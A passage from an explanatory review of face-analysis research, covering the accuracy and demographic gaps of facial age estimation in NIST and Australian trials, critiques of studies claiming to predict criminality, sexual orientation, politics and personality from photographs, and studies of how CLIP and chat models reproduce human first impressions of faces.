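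At a challenge age of 25, the six algorithms in the 2024 report let through between 5% and 35% of 17-year-olds in the immigration office photographs. These rates are well above the 2% in the example, partly because real errors are not always centred on the true age. Lower-quality pictures raised the rates further. An algorithm from the company Incode let through 3% of girls aged 14 to 17 in the office photographs and 18% in the webcam pictures. A selfie taken in a dim bedroom is probably closer in quality to the webcam pictures.

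Errors were almost always larger for female faces than for male ones, as they had been in 2014, and NIST does not know why. Make-up is an obvious possible explanation, but the researchers did not test its effect.

By August 2025, Hanaoka and colleagues had extended the results to 33 algorithms, which let through 2% to 52% of 17-year-olds. The table shows three algorithms from the original report and two of the best later ones. The "all" column is an average over both sexes and all six regions.

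| Algorithm | All | Girls, East Africa | Girls, East Europe | Boys, East Africa | Boys, East Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurotechnology, 2024 report | 35% | 39% | 12% | 76% | 6% |
| Dermalog, 2024 report | 13% | 13% | 31% | 10% | 4% |
| Yoti, 2024 report | 11% | 18% | 19% | 2% | 0.3% |
| Regula, 2025 update | 2.4% | 7% | 2% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Idemia, 2025 update | 1.9% | 3% | 3% | 0% | 0% |

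The group that fares worst varies by algorithm. Neurotechnology's failed to stop most East African boys, while Dermalog's made the most errors with East European girls. Some of the small percentages are based on very few errors, since the groups of 17-year-olds ranged from 316 West African boys to 1,563 East Asian boys.

Developers can remove a gap for some groups and leave it for others. With Neurotechnology's next algorithm, the share of East African boys let through fell from 76% to 12%, but the share of East Asian boys stayed at about 37%.

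A gap can also shrink in percentage points without shrinking in proportion. Yoti's first algorithm passed 9.0% of girls aged 14 to 17 and 1.2% of boys, while its third passed 5.6% and 0.8%. The difference fell from 7.8 points to 4.8, but girls were still about seven times as likely to pass.

Results improved again in 2026. In February, ROC's new algorithm had the lowest mean absolute error so far for West Africans, at 2.9 years for women and 2.5 for men, according to Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*. In May, newer algorithms had smaller errors and narrower demographic gaps. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that Innovatrics and Cognitec had reduced their errors for East African women, and that Dermalog had the lowest rate of minors passing at a challenge age of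 25, at 1.7%, give or take one percentage point. That is a large improvement for Dermalog, but close to the 1.9% of 17-year-olds who passed under the best algorithm the previous August.

### Where an age estimate decides access

Websites in the UK use face scans, among other methods, to check ages under the Online Safety Act. Children can get round the checks with borrowed logins or a VPN, which hides the user's location, according to *Age Verification for Online Safety Act* (2026), an article from CaraComp, which sells face recognition.

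Meta typically runs age estimation when an Instagram user tries to change their date of birth, and Snap when someone creates an account or opens certain features. Meta is now extending Instagram's age checks worldwide, but it has not publicly explained how a teenager can appeal a wrong result, according to CaraComp's *Instagram Age Verification* (2026).

A legal settlement involving Meta has also produced an accuracy standard, which CaraComp's *Facial Age Estimation* (2026) describes as a 3% error limit. The strictness of such a limit depends on the ages it covers. In NIST's 2024 test, with a challenge age of 25, ROC's algorithm let through 2% of 14-year-olds and 10% of 17-year-olds.

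Australia has set a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts and, according to CaraComp's *Age Verification Laws* (2026), has doubled its fines to 99 million Australian dollars. The government paid for a trial of the available technology before the limit took effect. Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025) covers age estimation, which the testers tried mostly on school students. The best systems had mean absolute errors of 1.3 to 1.5 years, but the average was much worse. The table shows how often six providers' systems judged people of each age to be at least 16, with no buffer.

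| True age | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged to be 16 or over | 38% | 59% | 73% | 86% | 91% | 98% |

A 15-year-old was almost as likely to pass the age check as a 16-year-old was. These figures overstate the systems' performance, because the testers left out two other providers whose results were consistently poor. The testers' report gives the share of 16-year-olds wrongly rejected as 8.5% in its text, but its table implies 13.9%.

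The testers suggest admitting people without further checks only if the software estimates that they are at least 19. That would stop many more 15-year-olds, but it would also require a second check for many 16- and 17-year-olds, who are old enough to have accounts.

For a limit of 18, the testers report that almost no one underage passes if the challenge age, the estimated age needed to pass, is set at 21 or 22. That looks optimistic given NIST's results. At a challenge age of 22, every algorithm in its 2024 report let through at least about 10% of 17-year-olds, although the best algorithms have improved since.

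### The Australian results by skin tone

In the trial, the mean absolute error was 2.55 years for people with the lightest skin (types I and II on the Fitzpatrick scale), 2.60 for types III and IV, and 3.01 for types V and VI, the darkest. The testers attribute such differences to photography and training data, both of which also affect face matching.

The testers concluded that there was "no significant evidence of adverse impact or systemic disparity". They based this on the four-fifths rule, which US regulators devised to detect discrimination in employment. In the testers' version, a group's average error is acceptable if it is between 0.80 and 1.25 times the overall average. The ratio for the darkest skin types was 1.11.

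This is a weak test of fairness for an age check, because the harm comes from wrong decisions at a threshold. If errors follow a bell curve and the challenge age is 25, the check would wrongly pass about 0.6% of people who have just turned 17 in a group with an error of 2.55 years, and about 1.7% in a group with an error of 3.01 years. Two groups could therefore comfortably satisfy the testers' rule even though one was wrongly passed almost three times as often. The real ratio could be larger or smaller, since the systems in the trial tended to overestimate teenagers' ages. The testers could have shown the actual difference by publishing wrongful passes and refusals for each skin type.

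Elsewhere in the same report, however, the testers mention more false positives for people with darker skin, and lower accuracy for some women and non-white users near the age limits. They acknowledge that they tested too few Indigenous Australians to judge how well the systems work for them. The Guardian later analysed the trial's data and found the software was less accurate for people with an Indigenous or south-east Asian background, according to Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial's statement on bias called into question in data analysis*. Young people from these groups were more likely to pass the age check, and older people were more likely to fail it.

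### Near the legal limit

No current estimator can reliably distinguish a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old. At a challenge age of 25, the Idemia algorithm in the table above let through 1.9% of 17-year-olds, but only 3.0% of 18-year-olds and 10% of 20-year-olds. Keeping minors out meant that nearly all young adults had to show other proof of age. The software is mainly useful for sparing older adults that step.

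A higher challenge age stops more minors but requires more adults to show proof of age. Raising it from 25 to 28 cut the share of 17-year-olds who passed Incode's 2024 algorithm from 4.7% to 1.5%. It would also raise the share of adults who had to show proof from 12% to 18%, assuming adults of every age from 18 to 71 used the service equally. The six algorithms in that report needed challenge ages of 29 to 33 to let through no more than 1% of 17-year-olds.

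NIST's tests also leave out deliberate deception. A teenager at home can put on make-up, change the lighting or try again. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, ten attempts would give an 18% chance. But one person's attempts are not independent, so a teenager who looks young may never succeed, while one who looks older may succeed on the first try. An operator can limit the number of attempts, but this also gives wrongly rejected adults fewer chances to pass.

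For most people close to the age limit, then, the decision depends on a document or some other check. The Australian testers note that young people, recent migrants and Indigenous Australians are less likely to have official identification. An 18-year-old without it may have no easy way to prove their age, even if the software is very accurate on average.

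## Predicting character, politics and sexual orientation from faces

Researchers have also trained software to predict criminal convictions, sexual orientation, political views and career success from photographs. They can compare most of these predictions with a record, such as a police file, a dating profile or a job history. Several studies report results far better than guessing. The main dispute is over which information in the photographs the software used, because a photograph also records a smile, a camera angle, glasses and sometimes traces of the website it came from.

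### Criminals and non-criminals

In *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*, Wu and Zhang (2016) republished their study of criminality with answers to its critics. They had collected 1,856 identification photographs of Chinese men aged 18 to 55, none with facial hair or scars. Of the 730 "criminals", 330 came from police wanted notices and the rest from a city police department, which supplied the photographs in confidence. The researchers found the 1,126 "non-criminals", whose jobs ranged from waiter to professor, on the web.

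Wu and Zhang cropped the photographs to the faces, removed the colour and evened out the brightness. They then trained four kinds of classifier and tested them on photographs held back from training. The best, a neural network, was right 89.5% of the time and had an AUC of 0.95. A program that classified every man as a non-criminal would have been right 61% of the time.

Three measurements stood out in the researchers' table. For criminals, the angle between lines from the tip of the nose to the corners of the mouth was 23% smaller, the upper lip was 20% more curved, and the inner corners of the eyes were 6% closer together.

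Bergstrom and West argue in Calling Bullshit's *Criminal machine learning* that the network may have learned to detect smiles. When people smile, the corners of the mouth move apart and the upper lip straightens, which would explain the two larger differences. People also tend to choose flattering pictures for a website, while a police force's identification photographs are not chosen to flatter. Bergstrom and West could not test this directly because they had only six sample photographs and some composite faces.

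Wu and Zhang replied that they had controlled for obvious expressions such as smiling. Their Chinese students and colleagues saw somewhat more relaxed faces in the composites, but no smiles. However, a relaxed mouth is also an expression, and Wu and Zhang admitted that they had not controlled for expressions that faint, so their reply does not answer most of the objection.

Other critics had noticed that only some of the men wore white-collared shirts. Wu and Zhang replied that they had cropped the pictures to the face before giving them to the software, which rules out the collars themselves as a cue. But they conceded that the collars pointed to a difference in social class, which they had been unable to control for, and they expected accuracy to drop if they could.

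In one of their own checks, they had given the photographs random labels and retrained the classifiers. Accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that the original classifiers had not simply memorised a small set of pictures. But this check can't show whether the classifiers relied on differences between police and web photographs. Random labels mix the two sources in both categories, so a classifier that relied entirely on the source would also fail.

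In another check, they added visual noise to hide any traces left by particular cameras. The network's accuracy fell from 89.5% to 76.9%, still well above 61%. But this kind of noise doesn't change the position of the mouth.

Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020), in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, showed that a classifier can easily reach high accuracy without learning anything about crime. They mainly criticised the retracted criminality study described earlier, which had reported 97% accuracy. Its "criminals" all came from one collection of printed mugshots digitised with a single model of camera, and its "non-criminals" came from five other collections.

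Bowyer and colleagues took 1,721 pictures from the same mugshot collection and 1,721 from a standard set of ordinary face photographs. They reduced each picture to a record of the directions of edges in small squares and trained a simple classifier on 60% of them. It correctly classified 95.9% of the remaining pictures. They then gave it 689 pictures from a third collection, in which they expected almost nobody to have a conviction. The classifier labelled 63% of these people as criminals.

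Wu and Zhang had prepared their pictures more carefully, so this experiment doesn't prove that their network relied on the same kind of shortcut. But they never tested it on men whose photographs all came from one source, so its 89.5% accuracy is weak evidence of a link between faces and criminality. Bowyer and colleagues suggest comparing identical twins when only one has a criminal record, or two similar-looking people cut from the same group photograph. They also want journals to reject any study in which the photographs for each label come from a different source.

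Even with a perfect set of photographs, a developer would still have to decide who counts as a criminal. Bowyer and colleagues imagine five pictures of one man, taken before he thinks of a crime, after he decides to commit it, after he commits it, while he is in prison and after his release. Any way of labelling them implies either an odd theory about when his face changes or a belief that some people are born criminals. Laws also vary, so someone who smokes cannabis may be a criminal in one US state but not in another.

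Court records also reflect whom courts choose to convict. Calling Bullshit cites research in which juries were more likely to find unattractive people guilty. A classifier could therefore find a real difference between convicts' faces and other faces that results from how courts behave. Wu and Zhang later called it "a serious oversight" to have accepted convictions without question.

### Sexual orientation in dating photographs

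Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski avoided the worst of these problems in their 2018 study of sexual orientation, because all the photographs in their main sample came from the same US dating website. They began with 130,741 pictures and kept 35,326 clear ones of 14,776 people, with equal numbers of gay and straight people, according to KQED. Everyone was white. They labelled people as gay or straight by the sex of the partner each person was looking for.

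The researchers used VGG-Face, a network built to recognise individuals, to turn each face into an embedding, and trained a simple classifier on the embeddings. With one picture per person, the classifier had an AUC of 0.81 for men and 0.71 for women. With five pictures, the figures rose to 0.91 and 0.83. Human judges who saw one picture per person scored 0.61 for men and 0.54 for women.

Wang and Kosinski thought part of the signal was biological. A classifier that used only the outline of the face, which they argued people can't easily change, had an AUC of 0.75 for men and 0.63 for women. They linked this result to the prenatal hormone theory, which holds that hormone levels in the womb influence both sexual orientation and how masculine or feminine a face becomes.

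The AI researchers Agüera y Arcas and Mitchell and the psychologist Todorov proposed a different explanation, which Leuner (2019) recounts and partly tests in *A Replication Study*. They noticed that in the study's composite faces, the straight woman wore eyeshadow and the lesbian woman did not, both gay composites wore glasses, and the straight man had more facial hair. They then asked 8,000 Americans 77 questions about their habits and appearance, and the answers matched these differences. For women, eight yes-or-no questions gave an AUC of 0.70, almost the same as the software's 0.71 from one photograph.

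"Do Algorithms Reveal Sexual Orientation or Just Expose Our Stereotypes?" attributes the differences between gay and straight people's facial outlines in photos to camera angle. A picture taken from below makes the chin look larger and the forehead smaller, and a picture taken from above does the opposite. If straight men and lesbian women more often hold the camera low, their jaws will look heavier, and software that measures only face shape will detect a difference caused by the camera angle rather than by bone structure.

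Leuner collected 20,910 new dating photographs of people from many countries, mostly white or Asian, and built three classifiers. The first copied Wang and Kosinski's method. The second used only the positions of 83 points on the face. The third used pictures blurred into a grid of 25 coloured squares, which preserved the rough colours but no recognisable features. The table gives their AUCs.

| | Men | Women |
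|---|---|---|
| Wang and Kosinski, one photograph | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Leuner, same method, one photograph | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Leuner, same method, three photographs | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Leuner, 83 points, one photograph | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Leuner, 25 coloured squares, one photograph | 0.63 | 0.72 |

Every classifier did clearly better than guessing, so the basic finding replicated. But the 25 squares did as well as the 83 points. Brightness and colour can vary with make-up, time spent outdoors, lighting or the phone that took the picture, so an AUC of this size could arise without any difference in face shape.

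Leuner's sample also has a weakness similar to that of the criminality studies. All the pictures of straight people came from one website, while more than 90% of the pictures Leuner downloaded of gay people came from two other sites, one for gay men and one for gay women. Leuner acknowledges that websites may compress pictures differently and that software could detect the traces. Some of the accuracy may therefore come from recognising the website. Wang and Kosinski's main sample did not have this problem.

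Leuner then tested the proposed explanations separately:

- **Beards.** In the sample, 57% of straight men and 44% of gay men had facial hair. When Leuner made the shares equal, the AUC for men was 0.67, almost unchanged from 0.68.
- **Glasses.** Balancing glasses also left the AUC for men at 0.67. But 20% of both gay and straight men wore them to begin with, so glasses could hardly have helped the classifier. The difference was among women, at 20% of lesbian women and 4% of straight women, and there were too few straight women with glasses to run the test.
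- **Camera angle.** No angle of the head had more than a weak correlation with orientation (0.16 at most). However, Leuner had already removed pictures in which the head was tilted up or down by more than 10 degrees, and these would have shown the effect most clearly.
- **Deliberate changes.** Agüera y Arcas and colleagues had photographed themselves in contrasting styles, changing their glasses, facial hair or make-up as well as the camera angle. Leuner's three classifiers gave the same answer for both pictures of each person. That is only six pictures of three people, and a classifier that called everyone straight would also have passed.

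Beards therefore explain little of the result, at least when recorded only as present or absent. The tests of glasses and camera angle were too limited to show much, and the only test of make-up compared two pictures of one woman. Leuner concluded that the roles of facial structure and presentation remain an open question.

Leuner's replication weakens the hormone explanation. The outline of the face was among the best predictors for Wang and Kosinski but one of the worst for Leuner, who got the best results from the eyes. A biological difference in the jaw should have appeared in both samples, although their ethnic mix differed.

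Kosinski and Wang answer many of their critics in *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation*, a set of notes last updated in 2022. They point out that VGG-Face was trained to recognise the same person in different pictures, which should lead it to ignore passing details. This argument is reasonable but incomplete, because glasses or eyeshadow that someone wears in every picture make that person easier to recognise, so the training could also lead the network to keep such details.

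They also report similar accuracy on Facebook pictures, which shows that the result isn't peculiar to dating sites, though people choose their Facebook pictures too. They argue that the dating pictures were not unusually revealing, because human judges did no better with them than judges in other studies had done with laboratory photographs. But their main finding is that software can detect cues people miss, so the dating pictures may have contained extra cues that the judges didn't notice.

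They have since weakened their claim about biology. The published paper claimed "strong support" for the hormone theory, as quoted in The Conversation's *Gay-identifying AI tells us more about stereotypes than the origins of sexuality*. In the notes, they say only that the findings are consistent with the theory and that they did not design the study to explore it.

Their best reply is that the cause doesn't matter much for privacy. If software can guess that a man is gay from his grooming and his choice of camera angle, he is exposed whether or not his jaw plays any part in the guess. The evidence supports this argument much better than the biological one. Kosinski and Wang also list a second replication, by a different Wang. Judging by its title, *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation* (2022), the signal comes from how people present themselves.

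### Politics in controlled photographs

Kosinski's 2021 study of political orientation had similar strengths and weaknesses. Software that compared everyday photographs of liberals and conservatives told them apart correctly 72% of the time. Human judges were right 55% of the time, and predictions from a long personality questionnaire were right 66% of the time. These figures come from The Calipers' *Deep Physiognomy*, a blog post sympathetic to face reading. According to the post, the software kept its advantage when Kosinski controlled for age, gender and ethnicity, which all help predict how people vote.

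The same post reports that liberals tended to face the camera more directly and look surprised, while conservatives more often tilted their heads and looked disgusted. Because these are habits of posing, researchers have to take the photographs themselves to find out whether anything else in the face predicts politics.

In *Facial recognition technology and human raters can predict political orientation from images* (2023), Kosinski, Wang and a colleague tested an algorithm on standardised pictures of people with neutral expressions who were not politicians. The algorithm could still predict political orientation when they controlled for demographics and self-presentation. The table shows which explanations such pictures rule out.

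| Possible source of the signal | Pictures people choose themselves | Standardised pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Smile, head tilt, camera angle | Possible | Largely ruled out |
| Make-up, glasses, jewellery | Possible | Largely ruled out |
| Camera, lighting, background | Possible | Largely ruled out |
| Age, gender, broad ethnic group | Possible unless controlled | Controlled |
| Weight, health, effects of sun | Possible | Possible |
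| Social class, region, finer ancestry | Possible | Possible |
| Bone structure | Possible | Possible |

A signal that survives in standardised pictures is in the face or on the skin, but it need not be innate. If the conservatives in a sample were older manual workers who had spent years outdoors, software could predict their politics from the effects of sun on their skin, even after researchers adjusted for age. The link would disappear in a country where outdoor workers vote for the left.

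The researchers then applied the algorithm they had used on the standardised pictures to profile photographs of politicians in the United States, Britain and Canada, and it again predicted political orientation. The first result was therefore unlikely to be a fluke of one sample. The second result doesn't identify the cause, since the three countries have similar cultures and might share the same links between class, appearance and politics.

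Kosinski and Wang describe three ways in which faces and traits could become linked. Character can change a face over time, the way people treat someone because of their face can change that person's character, or a third factor, such as hormones or upbringing, can affect both. A link found in controlled photographs is compatible with all three.

Human raters did about as well as the algorithm on the standardised pictures, whereas the algorithm was 17 percentage points ahead in the 2021 study. The two comparisons used different pictures and tasks, but the change suggests that much of the algorithm's earlier advantage came from how people pose and which pictures they choose.

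Other traits also become harder to guess from standardised photographs. In Scientific American's *Can We Read a Person's Character from Facial Images?*, Todorov describes a study in which people guessed social class from faces. They were right about 57% of the time with dating photographs but only 51.5% with standardised ones, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

### Personality and the careers of MBA graduates

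In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (2025), Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues used an existing algorithm to score the faces in LinkedIn photographs of 96,000 people with MBAs on the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They then compared the scores with the graduates' careers.

The scores predicted graduates' pay, seniority, moves between jobs and the rank of their business school. Guenzel and colleagues report in the 2026 version that the scores predicted these outcomes about as well as race, attractiveness or educational background did. They also found that people earned more when their scores fitted the demands of their occupation.

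Critics doubt that the scores measure personality. Gizmodo's *We're Doing AI Phrenology Again* notes that investigations have found commercial personality-reading tools extremely unreliable. The strongest objection is that the scores could correlate with careers even if they don't measure personality. If recruiters like a certain kind of face, people with that face will get better jobs, and any score that reflects it will predict pay. Success may also change the photograph, because a senior banker is more likely than an unemployed graduate to pay for a professional portrait.

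The scores correlated only modestly with grades and test results in records from leading MBA programmes, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (2025), so they are probably not an indirect measure of academic ability. They could still reflect looks rather than personality, since recruiters' taste in faces could also be unrelated to grades. Using pictures taken under identical conditions before anyone's first job would rule out the effects of success on the photograph, but recruiters' preferences could still produce the correlation between the scores and success.

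Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Your Face Predict Your Salary?* reports that the researchers considered biological explanations (genes and hormones) as well as how other people perceive someone and how that person chooses to appear in photographs.

They suggest that face scores may be harder to manipulate than questionnaires, on which applicants can give the answers an employer wants. This is doubtful once applicants know about the scoring, because they can smile, change the lighting or submit a different picture. The personality app described earlier assigned the same person a different temperament when they smiled.

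If the scores predict success because earlier employers favoured certain faces, using them would continue that favouritism, and the careers that followed would seem to confirm the scores. An employer might not care about the reason, as long as the predictions were right. Guenzel and colleagues warn of statistical discrimination, in which an employer judges people by the average of others who resemble them. Some companies have already sold this kind of assessment. In slides about their study, Guenzel and colleagues quote the recruitment company HireVue's claim that its video assessments gave "excellent insight" into social intelligence and personality.

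### Why a high AUC is not a verdict

Even if all these studies had used perfect photographs, their results would be of little use for judging a particular person. Suppose 5% of the population have some trait, and software correctly identifies 80% of the people who have it (its sensitivity) and 80% of those who don't (its specificity). Among 1,000 people, 50 have the trait and the software flags 40 of them. It also flags 190 of the other 950. Only 40 of the 230 people it flags, or about 17%, have the trait.

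In general,

share of flags that are correct = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

In a study where half the people have the trait, 80% of those the same software flagged would have it.

These assumptions are generous. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity correspond to an AUC of 0.88. Wang and Kosinski's classifier reached 0.81 for men with one photograph, which corresponds to about 73% sensitivity and 73% specificity under the same assumption. At a base rate of 5%, about 13% of the men it flagged as gay would be gay.

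Wu and Zhang used this formula to calm fears about their own research. They assumed that their network flags 89% of criminals and 7% of other men, and that 0.36% of men are criminals, which was their figure for China's crime rate. A man it flagged would then have a 4.39% chance of being a criminal. The 89% is the network's overall accuracy, but a slightly lower figure would barely change that chance. The base rate matters far more. A crime rate is not the share of men who have a conviction, and if that share were 5%, a flagged man's chance of being a criminal would be about 40%.

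In a more worrying example, Kosinski and Wang imagine 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, and a classifier with an AUC of 0.91, which required five pictures of each man in their study. A user picks the men with the highest scores instead of setting a fixed threshold.

| Men picked | Gay men among them | Expected from a random pick | Gay men missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 9 | 0.7 | 61 |
| Top 30 | 23 | 2.1 | 47 |
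| Top 100 | 47 | 7 | 23 |

Of the top 100, 53 are straight, so the software could not prove that a man is gay. It would still make a search much more efficient, because the top 100 contain nearly seven times as many gay men as a random hundred. A government that persecutes gay men might accept that error rate, and the 53 straight men would be in danger too. The example assumes that the classifier works as well on the general population as on men from a dating site, which nobody has shown.

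Kosinski and Wang compare their classifier's accuracy with that of mammograms. A woman with a suspicious mammogram has further tests, such as a biopsy, that can show whether she has cancer, but no medical test can show that software has wrongly labelled a man gay.

Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018), in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, also raised the base-rate problem. According to Leuner's summary, they objected to sorting everyone into gay or straight and suggested a third category for uncertain cases. That would reduce the number of wrong labels, but the software would still label straight men with very high scores as gay.

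### Software that predicts first impressions

Some researchers train software to predict what strangers think of a face, which avoids the question of whether the strangers are right. *First impressions*, a 2018 survey of such software, explains that the strangers' prejudices become part of the training labels.

In *Automated Inference on Sociopsychological Impressions of Attractive Female Faces*, a sequel to the criminality study, Wu, Zhang and Liu (2016) trained software to predict how people perceive a woman's personality and demeanour, using pictures of women whom internet users had characterised. This goal is more modest, and it is sounder because the labels match what the software is supposed to predict.

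Wu and Zhang also defended the earlier study as an attempt to teach machines "humanlike social perceptions". But its labels recorded whether each man's photo came from police files or websites, not how people perceived him. Their original paper had claimed "the validity of automated face-induced inference on criminality", which is a claim about the men themselves. Bowyer and colleagues trace the confusion to a misreading of Todorov, whose models predict what an average observer will say about a face. Todorov rejects the idea that these impressions reveal the person's character.

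Predicting impressions can itself be difficult, as researchers at George Washington University found with two sets of computer-generated faces. The first contained 300 random faces that Princeton students had rated for six traits, including trustworthiness, dominance and competence. For the second, psychologists used those ratings to work out which changes in shape make a face look more trustworthy, for example, and applied the changes in varying amounts to 75 other faces.

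The researchers trained a model to predict the trait scores from embeddings produced by FaceNet, a widely used face recognition network. On the altered faces, the predictions correlated with the scores at about 0.99. When they trained the model only on altered faces and tested it on the random ones, the average correlation was 0.32. In a simpler test, where the model chose between "trustworthy" and "not trustworthy", accuracy fell from 95% on altered faces to 46% on random ones, slightly below chance.

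The near-perfect result is less impressive than it looks. Each altered face's score was the amount by which the psychologists had set out to change it, so the model mainly had to recover a formula. The random split between training and test pictures also meant that versions of the same face could appear in both. The students' average ratings of the random faces were consistent, so the model had something to learn, but it mostly failed to learn it.

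The model did no better with real politicians. In earlier research, people saw candidates' faces for a second and judged which looked more competent. The candidate they chose had won in 68.6% of elections for US state governor and 72.4% of Senate elections. The candidate the model scored as more competent had won in 45.7% and 67.9%, and neither figure was significantly different from chance. The human result suggests that looks may influence voters, but it does not show that the winners were more competent.

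One likely reason for the failure is that developers build recognition networks to give the same person similar embeddings whatever their expression. The researchers found that the altered versions of a face had similar embeddings even when some looked much more trustworthy than others, which makes these networks poorly suited to predicting impressions that depend on such differences.

Other models have done better. In *Predicting First Impressions with Deep Learning*, McCurrie, Beletti and colleagues (2016) trained a network directly on crowd ratings of real photographs and reported strong correlations with the crowd's judgements. The 65-feature model described earlier also worked on new photographs. Software can therefore learn to predict first impressions from suitable examples, but success on artificial faces is weak evidence that it will work on real ones.

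## How general-purpose AI models judge faces

Developers who want software to predict people's first impressions usually start by collecting ratings of faces. General-purpose AI models learn to predict these impressions without this step, from pictures and text on the web. If a user shows a chatbot two strangers and asks which looks more competent, it will often pick the face that most people would pick, even though its developers did not set out to teach it that.

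### From captions to character

The simplest example is CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. It has two neural networks. An image encoder turns a picture into an embedding, and a text encoder turns a phrase into an embedding of the same length. OpenAI trained the two together on about 400 million web pictures and their captions.

Suppose one training step uses four pictures and their captions. The software computes the cosine similarity of every picture with every caption, which gives 16 numbers. It then adjusts both networks slightly to raise the similarity of the four matching pairs and lower that of the other 12. After many steps with far more pairs, a picture of a dog has an embedding close to that of the text "a photo of a dog".

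Training treats words about character the same way. If people often write "friendly" or "trusted" next to pictures of smiling faces, training moves the embeddings of those words and faces closer together. It doesn't distinguish captions by people who knew the person pictured from captions by people who were only reacting to the picture.

Anyone can then use CLIP as a classifier by writing the categories as phrases. Suppose a woman's photograph has a similarity of 0.24 with "a trustworthy person" and 0.22 with "an untrustworthy person". The software multiplies both numbers by 100 and applies the softmax formula described earlier:

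p = e^24 / (e^24 + e^22) = 1 / (1 + e^−2) ≈ 0.88

The model gives her an 88% probability of being trustworthy and a 12% probability of being untrustworthy. Without multiplying the similarities by 100, the probabilities would be 50.5% and 49.5%. The factor of 100 comes from training, where it helps separate the right caption from the wrong ones, and is unrelated to how much a face reveals about honesty. Softmax depends only on the difference between the scores, so a photograph of a chair with similarities of 0.14 and 0.12 would also be rated 88% trustworthy.

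*Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* (Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues, 2024) compared 43 versions of CLIP with human judges. The study used 1,004 computer-generated faces, each rated for 34 attributes by at least 30 people. Where possible, the researchers compared each face with two opposite phrases, such as "someone who is outgoing" and "someone who is shy", rather than a phrase and its negation, because CLIP handles negation badly and may match "a photo with no apples" to a picture of apples.

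The models matched the human ratings best for visible attributes such as happiness, gender and age. The more people agreed with one another about an attribute, the more closely the models matched them, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.76 in the three model families.

The amount of training data also mattered. For 17 of the 34 attributes, models trained on 407 million pairs of pictures and captions were significantly closer to human ratings than models trained on 80 million. Going from 407 million to 2.3 billion pairs made little further difference to most attributes, but it brought the models closer to people's impressions of trustworthiness and sexuality, which a face doesn't directly show. This is probably because captions reflect these impressions less consistently, so a model needs more examples to learn them. More data therefore made the models better at reproducing strangers' judgments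 of who can be trusted, which the experiments with real money showed to be poor.

Different versions of CLIP can give very different results, so an audit of one version may not apply to another. In *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females*, Siddiqui, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) had four versions search a racially balanced collection of faces for the 100 that best matched each of 33 healthcare jobs. All four picked mostly women for "nurse" (90–99%) and mostly men for "paramedic" (73–79%). But for "dermatologist", one OpenAI version picked 78% men and another picked 24%, although both had learned from about 400 million image–text pairs.

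### What changes CLIP's impression of a face

Comparing ordinary photographs of different groups can be misleading, because the groups may also differ in how much they smile or how they are lit. To avoid this problem, Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024) used artificial faces in *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*. The set was built from 100 starting faces, each with Asian, Black and white versions of a man and a woman. Each of the resulting 600 faces appears in 30 pictures that vary in age, smile, lighting or head angle, for a total of 18,000 pictures.

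The researchers measured how much closer a picture was to a phrase with an adjective than to the same phrase without one:

score = similarity(face, "a photo of a friendly person") − similarity(face, "a photo of a person")

They took the adjectives from psychological theories of how people judge each other and grouped them into eight dimensions, such as warmth, competence and conservative beliefs.

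Changing a person's smile altered CLIP's scores more than changing their age did, and changing the lighting altered them about as much as changing age. The largest differences were between people of the same race and gender. Group membership therefore explains only part of how CLIP scores a face, and an auditor who ignores expression could mistake an effect of smiling for an effect of race.

Black women's scores were often extreme. They had the lowest competence scores of any group when they smiled least and the highest when they smiled most. Their competence scores also fell most steeply with age, while men's stayed roughly constant.

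These extreme scores don't always mean a worse impression. Frowning Black women had the lowest scores on seven of the eight dimensions, and those seven include both progressive and conservative beliefs. CLIP seems to connect these faces less strongly with many descriptions of character, flattering or not.

The age patterns for Black women did not show up in two large collections of real photographs. Hausladen and colleagues think differences in expression, lighting and pose hid them. That is plausible, but since the patterns appeared only in controlled artificial faces, they might also come partly from the software that generated those faces. The team tested only one version of CLIP.

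### How chat models take in pictures

Chatbots such as ChatGPT answer questions about a picture in words, so they need more than a similarity score. In a typical design, an image encoder divides the picture into small squares, or patches, and turns each into a list of numbers. A connecting network converts these lists into "visual tokens" that the language model can process. These tokens pass through the same layers as the words in the user's question, and the model writes its answer one piece at a time.

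Some chat models use CLIP as their image encoder, so they can inherit associations that CLIP learned from captions. The language model also learns associations from books, news and web pages, in which many writers have described faces as honest or shifty. Developers then train the model further on human feedback, partly to stop it from giving prejudiced answers.

### Thirteen experiments on competence and trust

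*Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* (Lehr, Lothe and Banaji, 2026) is the most extensive test of whether that training covers judgments of character. In 13 experiments with nearly 8,000 trials, the researchers showed chat models two faces at a time and asked which person had more of some quality.

Nearly all the faces were computer-generated. Psychologists had used the method described earlier to make ten base faces look more or less competent and ten look more or less trustworthy. Lehr and colleagues used pairs that differed by two, four or six standard deviations on this scale. They swapped the order of the faces and asked both positive and negative questions, such as who looked more competent and who looked more incompetent.

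GPT-4o (chatgpt-4o-latest) picked the face that people would expect in 88% of trials about competence and 73% of trials about trustworthiness. When the faces differed most, the figures were 98% and 97%. The model also described the less competent-looking person as lazier and the less trustworthy-looking one as more selfish. When it compared photographs of rhesus macaques, it judged the monkey that people had rated as nicer to be more trustworthy in 66% of trials.

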